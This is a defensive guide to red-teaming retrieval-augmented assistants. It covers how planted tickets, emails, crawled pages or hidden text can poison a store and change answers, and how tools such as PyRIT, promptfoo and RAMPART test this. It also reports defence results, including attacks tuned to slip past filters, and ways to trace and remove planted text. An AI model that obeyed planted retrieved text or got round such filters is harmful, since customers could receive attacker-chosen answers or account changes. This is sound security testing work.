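| Write path | Markers stored intact | Pairs retrieved | Answers changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 20 of 20 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 60 | 9% |
| Email connector | 18 of 20 | 30 of 90 | 3 of 30 | 3% |
| Web crawl of a page the company owns | 10 of 20 | 6 of 50 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| All | 48 of 60 | 96 of 240 | 12 of 96 | 4% |

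Support tickets account for three-quarters of the successes, although the team planted equal numbers of markers on each path. The crawl has no successes, but its payloads reached the model only six times. Even if those six trials were independent, a true effect rate of up to 39% would be consistent with the result. The fixed-context runs, in which the tester places markers directly in the prompt, provide more evidence. Suppose the ten crawled markers that reached the store, tested with five questions each, change 7 of 50 answers in these runs. The model would then be following crawled text about as often as other text, and the crawl's lack of successes would be due to storage and ranking.

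The ten missing crawl markers also need an explanation. If all of them were on pages that exceeded the crawler's size limit, the 50% storage rate is a result of the test pages' length, and an attacker could avoid the limit by writing a shorter page.

### How much 300 attempts can prove

Suppose the campaign had produced no changed answers at all. If the true attack success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

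$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%. An application that answers 10,000 matching questions a month could therefore still give 100 altered answers.

Five questions about one document are not independent, though. If the pipeline loses the marker, all five fail together, and if its wording happens to suit the search, several may succeed together. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of grouping with an effective sample size:

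$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of questions per marker, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 60 markers with five questions each, the limits after a campaign with no effects are approximately:

| ρ | Effective attempts | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% |
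| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

If a campaign has no effects, every result is the same, so ρ for changed answers can't be estimated from it. The cautious choice is to treat the 60 markers as 60 trials and report an upper limit of about 5%.

Under the same adjustment, adding markers helps more than adding questions per marker. If ρ is 0.5, doubling the questions to ten per marker raises the effective number of attempts from 100 to only 109, while doubling the markers raises it to 200. Repeating the same prompt adds even less, since it measures only how much the model's answers vary between runs.

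A rate above zero also needs a range. For 12 changed answers in 300 independent attempts, the Wilson method gives 2.3% to 6.9%. With 100 effective attempts, the range widens to 1.6% to 9.8%. To avoid estimating ρ, a team can draw 60 markers at random from its own 60, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate with each marker's five results kept together. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the range. This method fails if no answers changed, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

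All these calculations assume that the markers are independent, but a single fault can break that assumption. For example, one overnight crash of the email connector would remove 20 markers at once. Seeding each path on several different days reduces the problem.

Automated tests often use far smaller samples. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, that an action be safe in at least 80% of runs. An example in its documentation uses that threshold with five runs, so four safe runs should be enough to pass. An agent that behaved unsafely 40% of the time would still pass about one time in three. A test like this can catch a sudden, large change after an update, but a pass is weak evidence that the agent rarely behaves unsafely.

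### What the guides and tools cover

OWASP presents its GenAI Red Teaming Guide, one of its several overlapping guides, as a method for assessing both models and the systems around them. According to Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*, an introduction published by the testing company Promptfoo, the guide dates from January 2025 and covers model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and run-time behaviour. Sauter reports that it recommends testing RAG systems for factuality, relevance and groundedness (whether the retrieved text supports the answer). These tests are useful for measuring quality but poor at detecting poisoning. If an assistant repeats a false ticket about account recovery, its answer is still relevant and grounded. Only the factuality test could catch the error, and only if the evaluator knows the right answer from another source.

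The OWASP AI Testing Guide lists 32 tests, including indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02) and embedding manipulation (AITG-APP-08). No test title mentions tenant permissions in a shared store or the removal of deleted documents, so a team that plans from the titles alone could leave both out.

The OWASP AI Exchange guide comes closest to a test plan for the retrieval layer. It recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials and counts retrieving an unauthorised chunk as a failure, even if the model doesn't use it. It also covers forged metadata, reconstruction of text from embeddings, and deletion from both index and cache. It recommends reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and listing any untested write path as a finding.

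Tools differ in where they introduce the test text and in what they can observe:

| Tool | Can it plant documents? | Can it read search results? | What it normally judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | No, it builds the text into a prompt | No | The model's response |
| promptfoo | It writes them, and the tester adds them to the store | Only if the tester's connector returns them | The answer |
| PyRIT | Yes, through an upload or storage location that the tester connects | Only if the application returns them | The response |
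| RAMPART | Yes, in sources such as OneDrive | It sees what the tester's adapter exposes | Tool calls and responses |
| raginject | Yes, directly in the store | Yes, if the application returns its sources | Retrieval and the answer, separately |

garak is a scanner for weaknesses in language models. Its "latentinjection" probes combine an instruction, some surrounding text and an injection in a single prompt. They are close to a fixed-context test, but the surrounding text comes from garak's own templates unless the team rebuilds the application's prompt. Nothing in such a test passes through a search.

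The open-source tool promptfoo can work in a similar way. Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* simulates compromised context by placing text in a prompt variable. It also shows how to write a connector that returns the retrieved documents along with the answer, which would give the team a retrieval record to analyse. The checks it demonstrates, however, grade only the answer.

A separate promptfoo command writes poisoned versions of documents that the tester supplies. Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* says the command saves a summary with each document's original location, its altered text and the intended result. The team can start its marker register from this summary, but has to add write paths, target questions and removal dates. The command also sends the full text of every document to a remote service and cannot run without that service. A team should therefore give it invented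 articles, unless the written authority allows the company's own documents to be sent outside the company. Somebody should read the output before planting it, because the command may write hostile instructions even if the campaign permits only harmless markers.

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automated red-teaming, can use an application's real write path. Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* describes one component that places the text and another that triggers the application to read it. A manual version pauses while the tester triggers the application and pastes in the response. One demonstration, Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, puts a file in Azure cloud storage for an AI system to summarise. The raginject documentation lists planting documents as not built into PyRIT. That may be accurate if it means writing to a vector store, but uploading through the application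 tests more of the pipeline.

In another demonstration, Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)*, PyRIT uploads an altered résumé to a hiring application and asks for the best candidate. The output includes search distances, where lower means a closer match. The new résumé ties for first place in the search results at 0.3151, well ahead of the first genuine candidate at 0.4756, but the application gives it a match score of 0 and chooses someone else.

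The résumé it ties with seems to be left over from an earlier run, since it has the same distance and its file name looks like a timestamp from about six minutes before. It is one of the five results, so even this short demonstration may have measured a store that the previous test had altered.

RAMPART builds on PyRIT and is meant for engineers who want to run the same tests after every change. It places text in a data source, waits for indexing, sends an innocent request and checks what the agent did. It suits agents well because it can inspect their tool calls. But if the adapter doesn't expose the search results, a safe outcome could mean that the agent never retrieved the text.

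Of the five, raginject comes nearest to reporting the stages separately. In a sample report in its documentation, the search retrieved 19 of 52 planted documents and the model obeyed 11 of those 19, so 11 of 52 attempts succeeded. Its main score excludes documents that the search didn't retrieve, because a defence can't be credited with stopping an attack that never reached it. The main score for that run would be 42% blocked (8 of 19), while 79% of all attempts failed (41 of 52). Both figures are correct, but either would be misleading without its denominator.

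For the help desk, a team could seed the tickets and emails with PyRIT or RAMPART, write its own script to query the search function and run the fixed-context tests, and use raginject's counting method. The script is the most company-specific part because it has to reproduce the application's filters, query rewriting and prompt.

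## Acting on the results

A finished campaign shows how far each marker got. The team then has to work out which stage needs fixing and who can fix it, because different people probably maintain the connectors, the search and the prompt.

| What the team observed | Likely stage | Who repairs it | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline never stored the marker | Intake or extraction | Ingestion team | Find out whether a control or a crash stopped it |
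| The store holds text that no reader could see | Extraction | Ingestion team | Hold back files whose extracted text differs from the page |
| The store holds the marker, but no search returns it | Index, filter or ranking | Search team | Search for the marker's own text |
| The marker appears for unrelated questions | Ranking | Search team | Read the chunk and see what competes with it on those subjects |
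| The search returns the marker, but the model ignores it | Write path and ranking | Owner of the document source | Decide whether text from that path should answer the question at all |
| The payload changes the answer | Every stage up to the model | Application team | Take that write path out of the search until a repair is ready |
| The wrong tenant retrieves the marker | Permission check | Platform team | Switch off the affected search feature |
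| The search still returns the marker after deletion | Synchronisation | Ingestion team | Look for the string in every index and derived store |
| The search no longer returns the marker, but answers still contain it | Answer cache or chat history | Application team | Empty the cache |

Some of these patterns may need no repair. An intake check may have correctly blocked a marker that never reached the store, and a marker that no search returns may have ranked below better articles. If a search for the marker's own text finds it, the index works, and the team can record the score margin and move on. If that search fails too, genuine articles may also be missing from customers' results.

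Engineers should make one fix at a time and repeat the probe after each. If they change the loader and the reranker in the same release and the marker disappears, they won't know which change removed it.

### Ranking the findings

The seriousness of a finding depends on who can write the text, whom it reaches, what the application can do, and how long the text lasts:

| | Less serious | More serious | Most serious |
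|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | A few named administrators | Any employee or customer | Anyone, without an account |
| Who is reached | The writer alone | One team or tenant | Every tenant |
| What the application can do | Show an answer | Read private data | Send data out or change records |
| How long the text lasts | It expires within hours | Until a scheduled review | Until someone happens to notice |

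Averaging the four into one score would be a mistake, because one of them alone can make a finding serious. If the application can change a customer's bank details, a finding may need an urgent fix even though only employees can write to the store. A search that returns another tenant's salary letters is already a breach, whatever the model does with them.

For findings with similar consequences, a rough count of altered answers helps to set the order:

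$$A = n \times h \times e \times t$$

Here n is the number of relevant questions a day, h the retrieval hit rate, e the effect rate, and t the number of days before someone removes the text. Suppose customers ask 40 relevant questions a day. A planted ticket with a hit rate of 0.4 and an effect rate of 0.125 alters two answers a day, or 180 if it stays for 90 days. A planted wiki page with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 alters 18 answers a day, but only 36 in total if a colleague reads the page and deletes it after two days. The ticket had lower rates in the test but alters five times as many answers. Removing planted text faster can therefore help as much as improving the ranking, and it may take less work.

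### When the model ignores the payload

If the search returned the planted text but the model ignored it, whether engineers should close the ticket as harmless depends on what the store is for. In an application that summarises product reviews, the search has to return strangers' text, so retrieving planted text is not a fault unless it changes the answer.

The help desk's owner, by contrast, probably never decided that one customer's ticket should help answer another customer's question. If the search uses tickets that way, it is a finding, because the retrieval layer lets strangers influence answers without approval. The finding deserves a lower rating than a payload that works, but it should stay open even if a new model ignores the payload more reliably, because a later model may not.

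The payload may also have failed only because it was an instruction, and newer models seem to resist instructions better than false claims. Before rating an ignored instruction as minor, the team should put a false but harmless claim in the same position.

The report can set a condition within the company's control for closing the finding, such as tickets from other customers appearing in the top five results for fewer than 1% of test questions. If the owner decides the benefit of searching old tickets outweighs the risk, the record should name the owner and set a date to review the decision.

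### Repairs at entry

The simplest repair is to stop text from an untrusted path reaching people who don't need it. The help desk could put customer tickets in a separate index that only support agents can search. An agent who finds a good solution there can write it up as a wiki article, which a colleague then reviews. A false claim in one customer's ticket can then reach another customer only if an agent copies it without checking it. However, the assistant can no longer use a solution until somebody has written it up.

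If a path has a reviewer, they should approve the extracted text instead of the page, as well as any later edits. For résumés and other files that nobody reviews, the pipeline can run the OCR comparison described earlier and hold back any file whose extracted text differs from the page. Liu and Ming's tests of OpenDataLoader showed that a loader's own filter is a weaker control.

Many ordinary presentations have speaker notes, so the pipeline could store these in a separate field, labelled as text that readers don't normally see, and exclude it from search.

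These measures are based on how the pipeline works, and there are few measurements of how much they reduce attacks. A company can measure the effect itself by repeating the storage probes after each change. If a repair cuts the share of markers that are stored from 80% to 8%, the highest possible attack success rate for similar markers also falls to 8%.

### Repairs at search

The application should apply permissions before it ranks documents, using the identity from the login. A filter that runs after ranking can reveal how many documents it removed, as the counting test on the bakery's restricted folder showed. The team should also make the search fail when the tenant is missing, so that a forgotten tenant filter produces an error instead of returning everyone's documents.

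Limiting how many chunks can come from one source makes it harder for an attacker to fill the prompt with planted text. PoisonedRAG succeeded about half as often with one planted text in the prompt as with five, so a limit of one chunk per source might halve the success rate of such an attack but wouldn't stop it.

How the limit defines a source matters more than how many places it allows each one. Five tickets can still take five places if each ticket counts as a source, whereas the attacker needs five accounts if the limit is per account. A limit on the whole write path, such as one place for all customer tickets, is the hardest to get around. It also helps the defences that run after the search, most of which rely on planted text being a minority of what the model receives.

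### Simple filters after the search

Filters can also remove planted text from search results before they reach the prompt, or check the answer for signs of it. Zou and colleagues tested several simple defences against PoisonedRAG, and none worked well.

Paraphrasing each question before the search cut the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A reworded question keeps its meaning, and an embedding model is supposed to match texts by meaning.

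They then tried filtering out chunks with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. This can catch garbled text, which scores high, but the planted passages read as fluently as the genuine ones because GPT-4 had written them and each began with an ordinary question. A threshold low enough to catch most of them also removed a large share of the clean texts.

Removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted passage was worded differently. Raising k to 50 reduced planted passages to about a tenth of the results, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions. The more elaborate designs Self-RAG and CRAG check whether retrieved text is relevant before using it, but the planted text was relevant to the question, so the attack succeeded 73% to 87% of the time.

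### Filters built for poisoning

Later filters look for traces that an attack is likely to leave. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the observation that a planted text has to match the question and also push a particular answer, often in a short space. Their filter, FilterRAG, asks a small language model to answer the question from one chunk at a time. It then calculates how densely the chunk is packed with words from the question and that answer:

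$$F(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in M}\mathrm{freq}(w,d)}{U(d)}$$

FilterRAG scores each chunk by counting how often it uses words close in meaning to words in the question or the draft answer, then dividing that count by the number of different words in the chunk. It removes chunks that score 0.2 or more. A ticket with 50 different words, in which matching words occur 15 times, scores 0.3 and is removed. A long article with 400 different words and 40 matches scores 0.1 and stays. The filter might also remove a short, legitimate FAQ entry that repeats the question.

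A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this score with perplexity and two other measures in a trained classifier. With GPT-4o writing the answers, the black-box attack gave these results, shown as accuracy / attack success in per cent:

| Set-up | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 90.7 / 9.0 | 86.7 / 5.0 | 83.1 / 2.0 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.0 / 93.0 | 12.8 / 83.4 | 11.8 / 86.4 |
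| Attack, FilterRAG | 82.0 / 9.1 | 84.0 / 8.0 | 77.3 / 3.0 |
| Attack, ML-FilterRAG | 89.9 / 9.4 | 83.1 / 8.0 | 80.3 / 3.0 |

Much of the remaining "success" would have occurred without the attack, since 9% of HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's phrase with nothing planted. The filters therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Accuracy was 1 to 9 percentage points lower than with the clean store. The smallest difference in the paper's results is 0.2%, which its conclusion gives as the maximum.

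The experiment's design also favoured the filters. The search returned two planted and two clean texts for every question, and the model received two of the four. In a real store, nearly every result is genuine, so a filter's main drawback is that it discards good chunks when there is no attack, which this experiment doesn't measure. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. In a test on MS-MARCO with GPT-4, tightening it from 0.2 to 0.1 cut attack success from 9% to 5% but reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%.

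*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers by examining the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, and the detector compares them with labelled examples of normal and poisoned answers. In their tests, it caught 96% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and raised false alarms on 0.1% to 7.5% of correct ones.

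Even at these rates, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, ten of them poisoned. With 98% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, the team gets about ten true alarms and 100 false ones. With a 7.5% false alarm rate, it gets about 750 false ones. RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using a commercial model through an API usually lacks. The tested models had at most 13 billion parameters. The detector also only flags bad answers and doesn't produce better ones.

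Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers of defense against planted instructions. The first screens the user's message, the second ranks retrieved text below the operator's instructions when the application builds the prompt, and the third checks the answer before delivery. On 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, the average attack success rate across three models fell from 71.4% to 11.3%. The false positive rate was 4.8%, and the median delay was 61.2 milliseconds. The average includes attacks typed by users as well as planted ones, so the rate for planted documents alone may differ. The second layer doesn't help against false claims that contain no instruction.

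### Defences that compare the retrieved texts

A defence can exploit disagreement between retrieved texts, such as when four articles give one answer and a stranger's ticket gives another. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately, then combines the answers. Its Keyword version keeps the words that enough of the answers share, while its Decoding version combines the model's predictions word by word. One planted text among ten then gets roughly one vote. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by their embeddings, removes suspicious groups, and resolves conflicts between the texts that remain.

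According to *SeCon-RAG* (2025), majority voting often fails when an attacker has planted many texts, while aggressive filtering may discard useful text when the attacker has planted only a few. Methods that treat each text separately also struggle with questions that require facts from two texts.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) compares RobustRAG with the paper's own filter, which uses attention weights. These indicate how much each word of the answer draws on each word of the prompt. The filter adds up the weights for each retrieved text and converts the totals to shares. If the shares vary too much, it removes the text with the largest share and checks again, up to a fixed limit. With ten texts, the default threshold corresponds to one text taking about 25% of the attention, instead of 10%, while the other nine split the rest equally.

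These are the results on RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, with one PoisonedRAG text among ten search results. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Mistral-7B, no attack: accuracy | Mistral-7B, attack: accuracy / attack success | GPT-4o, no attack: accuracy | GPT-4o, attack: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 50.0 / 23.4 | 69.8 | 55.6 / 26.6 |
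| RobustRAG, Keyword | 56.0 | 55.0 / 6.0 | 64.2 | 62.6 / 4.0 |
| RobustRAG, Decoding | 57.0 | 54.0 / 13.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attention filter | 64.0 | 56.8 / 8.6 | 63.0 | 61.4 / 9.2 |

The paper presents the attention filter as the defence that loses less accuracy when there is no attack, and with Mistral-7B it did. With GPT-4o, though, the Keyword version kept slightly more accuracy without an attack and blocked more attacks. The filter had to use Mistral-7B's attention in that test because GPT-4o's internals can't be inspected.

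All of these defences reduce accuracy on every question, while attacks affect only some. If a is the share of questions under attack, an undefended application using Mistral-7B averages (72 − 22a)% accuracy, and the Keyword version averages (56 − a)%. The defence therefore improves average accuracy only when attackers target more than 76% of questions. With GPT-4o, the threshold is 44%. For the attention filter, it is about 54% with either model.

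No help desk faces attacks on half its questions. However, the calculation counts all wrong answers equally, and an answer chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. It therefore makes sense to use a defence with serious drawbacks only for questions where such an answer would be dangerous, such as those about account recovery or bank details, and not for questions about payslip formats.

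Defences that compare retrieved texts also need enough genuine ones. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine texts support the right answer and that planted texts are in the minority. They note that if there is only one right text and one wrong one, the conflict can't be settled without outside information. Such a split is likely for a feature the payroll company launched last week, which is also the kind of subject for which a planted text is easiest to retrieve. Writing the missing articles therefore improves these defences as well as the ranking.

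A team should test any of these defences on its own questions in four runs, using the clean store and the poisoned store, each with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong propose this design because a defence can cause new failures while preventing others. Suppose the attacker's answer appears in 50 of 100 responses without a filter and 25 with it. The filter may have stopped 25 attacks, or it may have stopped 30 and let five succeed that would otherwise have failed. Dahal and Xiong also found that the choice of scoring rule can change which defence ranks first.

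### Attackers who know the defence

A filter that stops a known attack may fail against an attacker who has read how the filter works. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that defences which detect and remove planted text are fragile because an attacker can tune the text to avoid detection. Few of the published figures come from tests of that kind of attack. Edemacu and colleagues designed their filters to stop PoisonedRAG. They acknowledge that they did not test several other kinds of poisoning and that synonyms would defeat a version that requires exact word matches. Tan and colleagues tested three kinds of attack but acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to attacks adapted to it. *DenialRAG* reports that five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG, reduced attack success, but that some attacks still succeeded against each one in certain settings, even though the attacker did not know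 which defence was in use.

Choudhary and colleagues built attacks against their own filter, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. The attacker needed full access to the model and the exact genuine texts in the prompt, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) on a single question. An outsider who can only file a ticket has none of that access. But the test covered just 20 questions per benchmark, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, and less demanding attacks may also appear.

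*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter stayed highly effective when GPT-4 paraphrased the planted texts or people rewrote them. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't depend on exact wording, but an attacker who tries many versions and keeps those that pass would be a harder test.

A company should treat a published detection rate as the result for an attacker who hasn't adapted to the detector. Permission checks and separate indexes don't judge what a text says, so as long as the access rule works, an attacker's ticket can't reach customers who have no access to the ticket index, however well it is written.

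### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a customer reports that the assistant gave a false telephone number, the company has to find the text the answer came from. This is easiest if the logs hold the final prompt and the chunk identifiers for that request. Repeating the search later is a poor substitute because the store may have changed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method called RAGForensics, which starts from a reported question and its wrong answer:

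1. It retrieves the top-k texts for the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the texts that do, and searches again.
4. It stops when it has k texts that do not.
5. The team removes the texts set aside and asks the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the stored texts probably didn't cause it.

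In tests on three benchmarks, with 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks, the method missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. Asking the application's model which texts it had used was much less reliable, missing 19% to 33% of the texts planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. An answer's own citations are therefore only a starting point for finding planted texts.

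Zhang and colleagues also tested RAGForensics against two attacks by someone who knew how it worked. One misled the judging model about a text's purpose, and the other mixed the right answer into the planted text. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts. Each attack used one fixed trick, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But tracing has an advantage over filtering because the investigator already knows the wrong answer and can look for text that supports it. The method doesn't work against attacks meant to cause random errors, because there is no particular wrong answer to look for.

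RAGForensics can't distinguish planted text from an honest mistake. It would flag an old article with a telephone number that was right in 2024 but has since changed. Both kinds of text need correcting, but only planted text calls for an investigation of the account that wrote it.

A chunk may also mix good and bad text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tracing system that uses the logged question, answer and search results to find the responsible chunk, then the span of characters within it that best explains the answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents another method for tracing a wrong answer to stored texts.

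### Removing the text and finding other victims

Once the team has found the text, it should block the text from every search and save a copy with its metadata as evidence before deleting anything. It should also suspend the account or connector that delivered the text, or another copy may soon arrive. The team then deletes the text in the same order as it removes test markers, from the source document through indexes and caches to backups.

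The attacker may have planted more than one text. The team should look for others from the same account, address or upload session, and search the whole store for the false telephone number. A similarity search using the planted text can find reworded versions. Someone has to read the matches, because the search will also return legitimate articles on the same subject.

The customer who complained is unlikely to be the only one affected. The team can search the logs for other requests that had the chunk in their final prompt. For each one, it can run the saved prompt several times with the chunk and several times without it, in an isolated copy. If 240 requests included the planted ticket and 31 of the answers gave the false number, the company should first contact the customers who received those 31 answers. It should then check the other 209 for subtler damage, such as a missing warning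 or a refusal to answer.

The team also needs to search cached answers and chat transcripts, since people may have seen the false number there even if their own requests never retrieved the ticket. If an agent was involved, the team has to review its tool calls, because deleting a document doesn't undo the agent's account changes or recall messages it has sent.

If the company keeps prompts for only 30 days and the ticket was in the store for 90, it can't identify everyone affected. It can estimate how many people were by running saved questions from that period against a copy of the store that contains the ticket. It may also have to warn every customer who asked about account recovery.

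Removing a bad text sometimes leaves the question without a good answer. For wrong answers that the store did not cause, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a correct text that the search is sure to retrieve. The same fix suits a subject where the planted ticket was the best match.

### Retesting

After a repair, the team repeats the failed probe using the same document and questions but new unique marker strings, so that nobody mistakes a leftover marker for a new one. It then tries variations, because engineers may have fixed only the example in the report. If they fixed the loader to handle white text in a PDF, the next probes should use white text in a Word file and tiny text in a PDF.

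The team then adds both probes to its regression tests, which it reruns after later changes to check whether an old fault has returned. Each test should first confirm that the probe reached the stage under test. Otherwise, a connector failure would make every test pass.

Which tests to run depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Connector or loader | Storage, hidden text, metadata, updates and deletion |
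| Chunking | Split payloads, retrieval and fixed-context tests |
| Embedding model | All retrieval tests, hub counts and any similarity thresholds |
| Reranker or number of results | Retrieval rates, displaced chunks and the effect on answers |
| Roles, tenants or search filters | One marker for each identity, result counts and cached answers |
| Language model or prompt | Fixed-context tests, including false claims, and end-to-end runs |
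| Poisoning filter | Attacks and ordinary questions, each with and without the filter |

Changes can also stop the defences from working properly. Choudhary and colleagues set their filter's threshold using Llama 2 and found that it carried over well to other models, but a company should check this for itself. A similarity cut-off is even less likely to carry over to a new embedding model.

Permission and deletion tests should allow no failures. If a bakery's search returns even one of a clinic's documents, the release should wait. Tests of the model's behaviour need an agreed failure rate and enough trials. If a payload altered 9 answers in 100 before a repair and 3 in 100 afterwards, the repair may have done nothing, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight even with no real change.

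Tests run only after the company's own releases would miss changes made by others. A supplier may update a hosted model without notice, and a crawled website may get a new owner. The team should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and run a small set of tests every week even if the company has changed nothing.
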